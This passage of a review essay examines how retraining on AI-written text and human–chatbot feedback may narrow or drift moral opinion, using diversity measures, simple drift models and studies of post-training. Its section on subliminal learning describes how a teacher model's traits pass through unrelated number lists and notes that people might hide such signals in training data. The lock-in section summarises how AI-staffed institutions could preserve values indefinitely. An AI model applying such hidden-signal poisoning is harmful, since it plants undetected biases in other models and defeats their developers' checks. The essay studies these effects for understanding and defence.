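Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual measures show any damage. Results from the first generation support this, because the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed while the gap widened. By the fifth generation, that score had also fallen, from 42% to 32% or lower. The researchers also point out that the model got better at predicting its training text, but this is weak evidence that the model was undamaged, because the text was its own and had probably become more predictable. Moral text often presupposes associations between occupations and genders, but such an association isn't itself a moral opinion.

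### Communities with little text

*Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that low-resource communities, which have few texts online or lack the money and computing power to collect data and train models, will be harmed first. Their languages and views are often already rare in training data, and synthetic text can easily exceed the little text they have. More human text would help, but it is expensive to collect. Using a theoretical model by Dohmatob and colleagues, Jarvis and colleagues calculate that a tenfold reduction in error would take 10,000 real examples, but 100,000 if a tenth of the data were synthetic.

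The sampling calculation supports part of their argument. If the view about the youngest child appears in 1% of posts in each of two languages, a sample of 10,000 posts in the larger language will almost certainly include it, but a sample of 100 posts in the smaller language has a 37% chance of missing it. Disagreements within a small community may therefore disappear from the training data first, and the resulting model may attribute one typical opinion to everyone in that community.

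Filtering could make this worse. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that choosing synthetic data by its resemblance to a small, unrepresentative set of real examples speeds up the loss of diversity. They have in mind hospitals and banks that can't share their records, but the problem could also arise with languages. If a developer's only reference texts in a language were scripture and government notices, its filter would favour synthetic posts that read like those texts over posts that read like people arguing at home. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss by combining information from several sets of real examples without sharing the raw data.

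Removing AI text is also harder in these languages, because the free detector that Visokay and colleagues used misses far more of it outside English. Jarvis and colleagues add that automatic filters may discard authentic but unusual language, such as slurs that a community has reclaimed, while keeping synthetic text written in a more standard style. They argue from known mechanisms and don't measure how quickly any community's moral views disappear.

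## How to measure a narrowing of moral opinion

The experiments on retelling and retraining mostly measured tone, structure and general variety, so they can't show whether moral opinion narrows. Researchers who study opinion more directly use several measures, two of which can give opposite results for the same texts.

### Counting views

One approach is to sort texts into views and work out each view's share, $p_i$. Entropy combines the shares into one number:

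$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Shannon entropy is zero when all the texts express the same view, and it rises as views become more numerous or more evenly spread. Its exponential is easier to interpret because it gives the effective number of views. A result of 3 means the texts are as varied as if three views were equally common.

Suppose 50% of posts say that Marta must move in with her father, 30% say that she should share his care with her brother, and 20% say that she owes him nothing. The entropy is 1.03, which gives 2.8 effective views. If the shares change to 80%, 15% and 5%, the number of effective views falls to about 1.85, although all three views still appear. If the original shares reverse instead, to 20%, 30% and 50%, there are still 2.8 effective views, but the most common opinion has become the least common.

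Researchers need a scale to detect that reversal. The table scores the three views on how much Marta owes her father as 10, 5 and 0. It gives the average, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and the Wasserstein distance from a survey of people, assuming that the survey found the original 50/30/20 split. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points by which answers would have to move to match the survey.

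| Shares scoring 10 / 5 / 0 | Effective views | Average | Standard deviation | Distance from survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 1.85 | 8.75 | 2.7 | 2.25 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

In the last row the compromise view has disappeared, so there are fewer views but a wider spread. A researcher who reported only the standard deviation would conclude that opinion had become more diverse. The distance column rises with both narrowing and drift, so it can't be used on its own to tell them apart.

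The effective number also depends on how finely someone sorts the texts. If half the people who say Marta must move in appeal to gratitude and half to religion, counting these as separate views raises the number from 2.8 to 4.0 without any change in what people wrote. The effective number changes little when rare views disappear. In the earlier case of one common view and twenty rare ones, losing seven of the rare views lowers it only from 3.0 to about 2.8. A plain count of views would show the loss, but only in a large sample.

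### Whose answers vary

Asking one model the same question many times measures how much its answers vary, and asking many models measures how much their answers differ from each other. The texts that users publish, such as the AI-assisted paragraphs that Röttger and colleagues had readers rate, may be more or less varied than either set of answers, because users ask different questions, state their own positions and choose what to post. Of these methods, only comparing successive versions of a model shows how its answers change over time.

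Suppose one chatbot always tells people like Marta to move in and another always tells them not to. Each has one effective view, but their pooled answers have two. If each chatbot instead gave both answers half the time, each would have two effective views, and so would the pool. Marta would find more variety in the second case, but a crawler that collected answers from both chatbots would find the same mixture in either case. The pool also depends on how many people use each chatbot. In the first case, if nine in ten people used the same chatbot, the pool would have 1.4 effective views.

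### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how much answers vary within and between models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and report detailed results for 25 of them. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the answers that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

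These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers written by people would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original comparison was with answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Jiang and colleagues describe that figure as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8 under one sampling setting. Some convergence remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

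Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the comparison in 750 new metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all answers but 1.9 across those that settled on a single metaphor, because some models had replied with several options. Moral answers raise the same difficulty. If a chatbot gives Marta the case for moving in and the case against, a researcher could record two views or one neutral view, and that choice might determine whether the model seems diverse.

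Similarity scores are a poor guide to moral verdicts. "She must move in with her father" and "she need not move in with her father" share nearly all their words but contradict each other.

Nobody has yet supplied a human comparison for these requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of them online, but didn't use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

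### Models compared with people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares models' moral judgments with human ones. It uses 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 51,776 judgments by commenters. The researchers asked each of ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. For the GPT models, the share of answers calling the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. The gap was about 34 points on the dilemmas that most divided people, where the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time. Pooling all the models' answers reduced the average gap only to 22 points, so consulting several chatbots would recover little of the human disagreement.

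The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than the commenters. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of the commenters'. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'. For each dilemma, they calculated the entropy of the values as a fraction of its maximum, which averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for commenters. If the maximum means using all 60 values equally, these averages are equivalent to using about 6.6 values equally for models and about 10 for commenters.

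This is the most direct evidence that models express a narrower range of moral views than people do, but the people were Reddit commenters, who don't represent any national population. The commenters also read the original posts, while the models read versions that another model had rewritten to disguise their source. The rewriting may have removed details that divided the commenters.

National surveys provide a broader comparison. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 kinds of conduct are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), in the languages that two international surveys had used in each country. They averaged ten answers per question and language. They then measured the distance between countries $a$ and $b$ by taking the difference in their average answers to each question:

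$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_{a,i}-v_{b,i})^2}.$$

Here $v_{a,i}$ is country $a$'s average answer to question $i$, and $n$ is the number of questions asked in both countries. Vicario and colleagues calculated these distances from the survey and again from the model's answers. In the model's answers, Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries were closer to the rest of the world than in the survey, while distances within each group stayed about the same or rose slightly.

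The study's design produces some of this convergence. The researchers built each country's profile from the model's answers in its survey languages, so two countries that share a language get similar profiles whatever their people think. English makes up 98% of the American profile and 86% of the Kenyan one.

The results also varied by topic. The model condemned bribery and tax cheating almost everywhere. On abortion, divorce, euthanasia and homosexuality, its answers varied much less between countries than people's did and clustered around values typical of rich Western countries. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model was more or less permissive on these topics than people outside those countries. On political violence, which people in nearly all countries reject, the model's answers varied more than people's. This extra variation would raise a diversity score, but the survey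 shows no matching disagreement among people.

Extra variety in a model's answers can also be noise. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had six open models answer a 36-question moral questionnaire 50 times for each of 19 countries, as if they came from that country. Mistral 7B's country averages were more spread out than those of a small Llama model, but on 34 of the 36 questions the differences between countries in its answers were not statistically significant. Larger models' answers were not consistently closer to people's. The average difference from human answers ranged from 0.817 for Qwen2.5 7B to 3.487 for Mistral 7B. These numbers are safer to use for ranking models than to read as points on the questionnaire's 1-to-5 scale, because one reported difference is 4.335 and answers on that scale can't differ by more than 4.

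The wording of a prompt can also produce narrow answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models told to answer as a "typical person" gave answers that were close to those of Catholic European countries and varied much less than people's answers. The similarity to those countries is informative, but the low variety is partly due to the instruction to answer as a typical person. Earlier work summarised in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that changes in the phrasing of questions and answer options also affect models' replies significantly.

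Most of these models are now old. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on ten survey measures for 40 countries. The models' placement of countries matched recent surveys well, but they were unreliable about how those countries' values had changed. However, a model could describe perfectly what people in Kenya believe and still give everyone the same moral advice.

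It is unclear whether models agree with each other more as they improve. Oliver and colleagues found mostly similar moral profiles in six chatbots. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models differed from one another and from a representative human sample, and that the differences grew with the models' capabilities.

### What post-training removes

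Comparing a model before and after post-training shows how much narrowing happens without any retraining loop. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made this comparison with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from every stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and used similarity scores to calculate the effective number of different answers. The 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 different ones before post-training and 1.8 after.

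One line of Olmo models first learned from answers by two teacher models and lost 62% of its diversity at that stage, and 78% on questions about values. Another line learned from a broader set of model-written answers and had lost 38% at the same stage, though it started from the first line's already narrowed model. Preference training then reduced the second line's diversity further, and both lines ended with a little over a third of their original diversity. A third set of models skipped both stages, was trained on tasks with rewards instead, and kept 93% of its diversity.

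On a story-writing task, one model line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so measuring only the wording would have suggested that variety had increased. Answers that scored as similar in meaning didn't always agree. On value questions, answers from the line with two teachers still often contradicted each other, although Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected several moral positions or incoherence. The other line's answers contradicted each other less. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also found less variety after post-training, in stories that began "Once upon a time", and larger post-trained models generally varied less than smaller ones.

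Preference training can turn a small majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) explains why. If answers expressing one view earn $\Delta$ more reward than answers expressing another, training multiplies the odds of the favoured view by $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where a larger $\beta$ lets the model move further from where it started. Suppose a model is evenly split on Marta's question and 55% of raters prefer the answer that stresses her freedom. A standard reward model turns that majority into a reward gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. The trained model then gives the majority's answer 88% of the time if $\beta$ is 10, and 98% if $\beta$ is 20.

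Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as the individual against the group. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. They also became worse at taking the other side when told to. By the end of training, Llama could hardly do so on multiple-choice questions, and it couldn't identify which answer the other side would give. After a little extra training on identifying both sides' answers, it could follow instructions to take either side more than 90% of the time, while mostly keeping its trained preference.

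A view missing from a model's usual answers may therefore still be available on request, or recoverable with a little training. Researchers need to measure both the usual answers and the views that can still be recovered, because Marta will probably get the usual answer unless she knows which other view to ask for. The experiments were deliberately one-sided, so they don't show how much the range of moral opinion in commercial models has narrowed.

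### Successive versions of a model

If the retraining loop is narrowing opinion, newer models should give less varied moral answers than older ones. Several studies have put the same moral or political questions to successive versions of a model. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) asked models which people a self-driving car should spare. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who obeyed the law, scoring 0.7 (0 means no preference). In later versions up to January 2024, this preference was close to 0. The preference for women over men fell from 0.5 to 0.2, closer to the human score of 0.1. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) compared 4,000 answers from GPT versions and found that the newer versions' answers were less left-leaning.

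These studies show drift in moral and political answers, but they measure the position of the answers, not their variety. They also can't show what caused the drift, because developers change the post-training, the data and often the size of the model between versions. Bhatia and colleagues found that a different set of example answers is enough to change a model's stance. Stable opinions across versions wouldn't rule out an effect of the loop either, since developers might have corrected for it.

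*The Moving Target* (2026) suggests how large these other changes are. It tested the trustworthiness of four families of open models over three generations. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points between neighbouring generations, compared with 2.2 expected from chance, and nearly half the changes were for the worse. If changes in moral answers are similar in size and roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 10 points. Detecting a loop that moved answers by one point per generation would then take about 400 comparisons between neighbouring generations.

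Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adds that studies of this kind don't report how small a change they could detect. One example is Naser's, which traced moral values across versions of 14 models. Kaplan proposes sampling the same model twice before comparing it with another, since any difference between the two samples must be noise. With 30 questions on a trait, each in six wordings, this method could detect changes of about 3 points in a consistent model and 6 to 11 points in less consistent ones.

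The models being compared must also either all reason before answering or all answer directly. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether it would turn down unnecessary power and resources. With reasoning switched off, it turned them down 30 points less often than a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the difference was about one point, which could easily be chance. Comparing an older model that answers directly with a newer one that reasons could therefore hide a real change or suggest one that didn't happen.

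### An experiment that would isolate the loop

Researchers could isolate the effect of AI-shaped moral writing on later models by training models that differ only in who wrote their moral text. The models would have the same architecture and starting settings. They would also train on the same non-moral text, which people would write because Liu and colleagues found that a teacher model's opinions can pass to a student model even through word puzzles.

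An experiment could compare four groups of models over several generations. The first group would train on human moral posts, with a new sample in each generation so that rare views could still disappear by chance. In the second, the previous model would rewrite those posts while keeping their verdicts. In the third, the previous model would write a quarter of the posts from scratch in answer to the same questions, and in the fourth, it would write all of them. If moral opinion narrowed in the fourth group but not in the second, the cause would be the views that models supply rather than their style. With five generations and five repetitions of each group, the experiment would take 100 training runs. Kovač and colleagues ran chains of 20 generations, which suggests that this is feasible for small models, but the results might not hold for large ones.

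Before the first run, a few thousand people would answer a set of moral questions under supervision, without a chatbot. The researchers would put the same questions to every model, before and after an identical round of post-training. For each generation, they would report the effective number of views, the average and spread of the answers, and the distance from the survey results. They would also check whether each model could still argue for the less common views on request. A difference between groups would count only if it was clearly larger than the differences among repetitions of the same group.

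This design covers the retraining loop but leaves out people's reactions to models. To study the human–model loop, the researchers could add a group of people who read the previous model's answers and then write posts in their own words. The next model would be trained on those posts.

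## How repeated reuse shifts moral opinion in one direction

A change too small to notice can start a drift in moral opinion, as long as models keep making it in the same direction. The best way to look for such a tendency is to examine how a model changes text in a single pass.

### What one pass changes

In *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) gave 12 open models 20,980 texts from social media and the news, half with moral content. They told each model to revise, rewrite or continue every text. A separate program then scored how strongly the old and new versions expressed five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

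Revising and rewriting hardly changed the overall strength of the moral language. Every model's average change was between −0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. But the order of the themes often changed. Among the ten possible pairs of the five themes, revision reversed the order of 8% to 22%, depending on the model, and rewriting reversed 12% to 25%. For example, a post saying that Marta should be loyal to her father and that he is suffering might keep its moral force after a rewrite but put the suffering first.

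Continuing a text had a larger effect, raising the strength of the moral language by 0.22 to 0.45. When the original had no moral content, the models tended to add some, mostly about authority and loyalty. When Greco and colleagues told the models to play down a particular theme while continuing a text, 10 of the 12 still produced stronger moral language overall. GPT-4o behaved much like the smaller models in a preliminary test.

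Only some of these changes could accumulate. The count of reversed pairs doesn't show which theme gained, and if one rewrite puts care above loyalty and the next reverses the order, there is no net change in opinion. The shift toward stronger language in continuations does have a direction, but it doesn't show which moral judgment the text supports, since "a good daughter stays" and "a good daughter may leave" could get the same score for loyalty.

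Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) looked at positions more directly in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*. In 2021 they had an early GPT-3 with little post-training summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works whose values often differ from those most common in the United States. A summary of an Australian firearms law, which treats gun ownership as a privilege conditional on public safety, described the law as a first step towards confiscating all guns and ending the right to self-defence, and urged Australians to oppose it. In other summaries, Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism became dating advice that assumed fixed differences between the sexes, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel became a case for controlling immigration. The summaries preserved the values in United Nations documents better, perhaps because many governments had already negotiated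 the wording.

These examples show that a summary can reverse a text's values, but they don't show how often this happens. Johnson and colleagues ran each English text six times and picked examples to illustrate the problem. One of their prompts was "TL;DR", which people on the web put before a short summary and sometimes before a sarcastic comment. A model with little post-training may therefore have been imitating someone arguing with the law. Current chatbots are much better at following instructions to summarise, so this failure is probably rarer now.

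### How small shifts add up

A simple linear model shows what a consistent shift could do over many generations. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how far moral verdicts move in each generation. Suppose people's posts give an average score of 5 out of 10 for how much Marta owes her father. Each language model writes posts whose average differs by $d$ from the average it learned from. The next training set takes a share $m$ of its posts from fresh human text and the rest from the model. If $y_t$ is the distance between the average in generation $t$'s training text and the human average, then

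$$y_{t+1}=(1-m)(y_t+d).$$

The distance stops changing when the human posts pull the average back by as much as the model pushes it away. Setting $y_{t+1}=y_t$ gives

$$y=\frac{(1-m)\,d}{m}.$$

Let $d$ be −0.2, so that each model shifts the average slightly toward requiring less of Marta. If a tenth of the posts are fresh human text, the drift settles at $9d$, or −1.8 points, and the average falls from 5 to 3.2. If half the posts are fresh human text, the drift settles at $d$, and the average falls only to 4.8. With no fresh human text, the average falls by 0.2 every generation until it reaches the bottom of the scale.

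The drift builds up slowly. When people write a tenth of the posts, it reaches about half its eventual size after seven generations and 88% after twenty. An experiment stopped after three generations would show only about a quarter of the eventual drift.

The calculation so far assumes that people's own views stay at 5. But the co-writing experiments found that assistants can change the attitudes people hold, and people who have changed their minds will write different posts. Suppose people move a fraction $k$ of the way from their original average towards the current average of the training text. The limit becomes

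$$y=\frac{(1-m)\,d}{m\,(1-k)}.$$

If $k$ is 0.5, the drift doubles. With a tenth of the posts from people, the training text settles at 1.4 and people's average at 3.2. The gap between them is 1.8 points, the same as when people didn't move. A researcher who compared the models' text only with present-day human opinion would therefore miss half the drift.

The least realistic assumption is probably that $d$ stays the same wherever the average is. In the chains that settle at a model's prior, the push weakens as the text approaches the prior, and it reverses if the text starts on the other side. If moral writing behaves this way, the same model could make one community's writing more permissive and another's stricter.

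### Political lean over twenty generations

An experiment on political tweets fits this second picture better. Kovač and colleagues tracked political lean, as well as quality and diversity, in their retraining chains. They sorted 2021 tweets by US senators into left-wing and right-wing, then made five collections from them in which the left-wing share ranged from 0% to 100%. After each generation, another language model scored the new tweets from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right).

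Chains that began far to the left or right moved towards the centre. Those that began moderately left-wing produced tweets that were further left, while those that began moderately right-wing produced tweets slightly left of centre. Recursive training therefore reduced, amplified or reversed the lean, depending on the human text.

A single resting point a little to the left of centre would explain all of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 is the centre, lower numbers are further left, the resting point is 45, and a chain closes half the distance to it. A chain that starts at 80 ends at 62.5 and one that starts at 20 ends at 32.5, so both become less extreme. A chain that starts at 48 ends at 46.5, which looks like amplification, and one that starts at 52 ends at 48.5, which looks like a reversal.

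The averages moved mainly because neutral tweets replaced extreme ones, so drift and narrowing occurred together. The shares of moderately left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same, and nearly all the tweets were still about politics. When Kovač and colleagues left out tweets scoring exactly 50, the resting point was even further left, which suggests that the tweets were pulled both towards neutrality and to the left. In the debate about Marta, the equivalent would be fewer posts saying that she must go at once or that she owes her father nothing.

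The evidence for a reversal depends on how accurately the scoring model placed the political centre. If it was a few points off, a lean that seemed to change sides may only have become milder. The researchers checked the model's ratings of text quality against human ratings, but they report no similar check for political lean. The chains also used small models and covered only American politics.

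### When retraining enlarges a bias

Unlike the tweet experiment, the study of biographies by Proskurina and colleagues compared repeated training on a model's own output with repeated training on human text. The gap in how well the model recognised men's and women's occupations reached 19.4 when it trained on its own completions of human openings, but stayed between about 11 and 13 when it trained on human biographies. Repeated training alone therefore doesn't explain the increase.

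Several existing gender gaps widened. The model recognised male nurses 9 percentage points less often than female nurses before the first synthetic round, and 43 points less often after the fifth. For attorneys, the disadvantage for women grew from 21 points to 49. Other gaps shrank, including the one for surgeons, which fell from 4 points to almost nothing.

It is less clear that the bias accumulated steadily. Another version of the experiment started each round from the same earlier model, so only the text passed from one round to the next. The overall gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round and then moved between 14.2 and 18.3 without a clear trend. The linear model would also predict that the drift levels off quickly, because the human openings made up nearly half of each biography.

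When the model wrote whole biographies, the gap between men and women eventually returned to roughly its original size instead of growing steadily. This is hardly reassuring, because a model can end up treating men and women more equally by making more mistakes about everyone. By the last round, the model scored no better than guessing on a general knowledge test, and the share of occupations it identified correctly had fallen from 80% to 72%.

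### People who learn from a biased model

People can also carry a bias forward in the loop between humans and models. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a bias from people to an AI system and back to other people. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

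The amplification came from noise in the answers. When the researchers trained the network on correct labels with a bias of three percentage points, it learned a bias of three points. When they gave it random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. Because the random labels had no relation to the faces, always giving the more common answer produced the fewest errors. A language model that samples its answers could reproduce the 53%, but one that nearly always gives its most probable answer would behave more like this network. Biases in answers to moral questions may be amplified in the same way, because people often disagree for reasons that the question doesn't mention.

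Next, a new group of people judged faces and saw the network's answer after each of their own. They had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before this stage. Now they chose it in an average of 56.3% of the answers they gave before seeing the network's, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. The bias didn't grow in a parallel experiment with people in place of the network. Participants changed their answer in 33% of cases when the network's answer differed from theirs, but in only 11% when another person's did.

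Part of this was due to the label. People who believed the network's answers came from another person still became biased, but less so. People who saw human answers labelled as AI also became somewhat biased.

These figures allow a rough estimate of $k$, the fraction of the distance that people move. They moved about 40% of the way to the network's position on average, and about 75% by the last block. In another task, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points. They moved only about 8% of the way. In the linear model, these values would multiply the eventual drift by about 1.7, 4 and 1.1 respectively, so the predicted drift depends heavily on which task most resembles moral opinion. People probably hold a view about their duties to their parents more firmly than an impression of faces they saw for half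 a second, but they may also consult a chatbot for years, which could move them further.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement with Stable Diffusion, a program that draws pictures from text. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. People were asked to pick the likeliest financial manager from six faces. They chose a white man 32.4% of the time before seeing some of these pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. There was no such rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead. The researchers don't know how long any of these effects last.

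The direction of the influence depends on the system. In the task with the dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people, who chose character traits to fit photographs of strangers, first alone and then with what they believed was AI advice. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes had a weaker influence, but it still removed their original bias and effectively reversed it. This advice became more persuasive when GPT-3.5 wrote a description of the person around the recommended traits. A human–model loop can therefore shrink a bias if the model leans the other way, and can create the opposite bias if the model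 leans far enough.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Removing moral text from the model-written part of a training set may not stop drift, because a student model can acquire a trait from a teacher model's output even when that output has no apparent connection to the trait. Liu and colleagues observed this effect, called subliminal learning, in their student models.

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for instance, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply containing anything other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before. The trait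 can also appear in answers to less direct questions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that mention owls when answering everyday questions, after training on numbers from an owl-loving teacher.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having started as the same model. The internal settings that affect their numbers then also affect their answers about animals, and do so in the same way in both models. Training the student to write numbers more like the teacher's therefore tends to move its other answers towards the teacher's.

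Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added settings and leaves the original ones alone. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions at the top of the conversation. One student model that had acquired a bias toward wolves mentioned them in 50% of replies when these instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 13% when the instructions were removed. Before training, the rate was 9%.

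Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect when they retrained a whole model, although a very small one. Teacher and student did not have to be the same model, but the effect was much stronger when they were. In that case, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any comparison student, and the median increase in these cases was 35 percentage points. When the two models had the same design but different starting settings and a different order of pretraining data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that earlier work has found transfer between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects, as web text does.

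A filter based on meaning would catch little in such data. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number appeared. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. Part of the signal is in the frequencies across thousands of lists, so no single list looks suspicious. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise concludes that structure in the teacher unrelated to meaning carries the bias. Using less of the teacher's output should help, since *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found stronger transfer with more output in models that handle both pictures and text.

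Filtering out moral text still removes the direct route by which a model learns moral opinions, which may be most of the problem when the text comes from unrelated models. The hidden route, through text that isn't about morality, matters more when a developer trains a model on the output of a close relative, as in some forms of distillation. Choosing a teacher from a different model family would weaken it. To check whether the student had still picked up the teacher's moral opinions, the developer would have to question it about moral issues and compare its answers with those of a second student, trained on the same kind of data from a neutral teacher. People could also publish text to influence future models. Nief and colleagues mention that malicious actors might hide signals in training data this way, though they consider the channel unstable.

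## When a shared belief becomes hard to change

Moral opinion that has narrowed or drifted can still recover if people change their minds when given a good reason. Lock-in occurs when they don't. It can happen unintentionally, because people trust a chatbot that learned from them too much. Someone with enough power could also keep a view in place deliberately.

### Entrenched views and enforced ones

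The phrase "value lock-in" is common in writing on longtermism, the view that influencing the very distant future is a moral priority. In *What We Owe The Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares present society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set. A critical review, Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), lists his view that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the book's contentious claims.

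Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how a regime could deliberately preserve its values. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Past regimes ended when foreign armies invaded, leaders died or their own soldiers rebelled. A dominant institution staffed by loyal AI systems would not depend on mortal leaders or human soldiers. It could keep many copies of the systems that embody its values and correct any errors in them. It could also give unfamiliar decisions to a fresh copy, whose values had not had time to change. The paper concludes that such an institution could feasibly last for millions of years, perhaps trillions, without claiming that it is likely to. Forethought's later essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions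 among events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill uses one name for different things. For moral opinion, the most important difference is what keeps a view in place. An AGI-run institution would keep its values whatever people came to think, whereas an entrenched view lasts only as long as people believe it. If nearly everyone in a country thinks that a good child never places a parent in a care home, the country needs no police to keep parents at home. A human–model loop could entrench such a view without government help, although a regime founded at that time might then enforce it.

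### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents the main theory of how the loop could entrench a belief. In its mathematical model, a group of people and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown quantity. Suppose it is how well people with advanced dementia do at home compared with in a care home, from 0 (far worse) to 10 (far better). In every round, each participant, including the chatbot, makes a new observation that is noisy but right on average, and adds it to a private average of their own observations. Each person then forms an aggregate belief by combining their private average with the chatbot's latest belief, and the chatbot forms one by combining its private average with everyone's latest beliefs.

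A trust matrix records how much each participant trusts each of the others. For one chatbot and three users, it is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&\lambda_1&\lambda_1&\lambda_1\\ \lambda_2&0&0&0\\ \lambda_2&0&0&0\\ \lambda_2&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row is the chatbot's trust in each user, $\lambda_1$, and the left column is each user's trust in the chatbot, $\lambda_2$. The other entries are zero because users don't talk to each other. Each further user adds a row and a column. Trust of 1 means taking someone's stated confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means counting ten reported observations as one. If $p_t$ lists how many observations each participant has made by round $t$, and $q_t$ lists how many each one's aggregate belief appears to rest on, then

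$$q_{t+1}=p_{t+1}+Wq_t.$$

This equation does not subtract evidence that a participant has already counted. Suppose there are 100 users, trust is 0.1 in both directions, and one user reports a belief based on ten observations. The chatbot counts them as one observation. Each of the 100 users then hears the chatbot's belief and counts a tenth of an observation. When they all report back, the chatbot counts a hundredth from each, which adds up to one again. Nobody has observed anything new, but the chatbot adds this evidence to its total as if it came from 100 independent people.

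Qiu and colleagues argue that real users and developers make the same mistake. Users treat a chatbot as an impartial third party, and developers train it on people's preferences as if earlier chatbots had not influenced those preferences.

### The threshold

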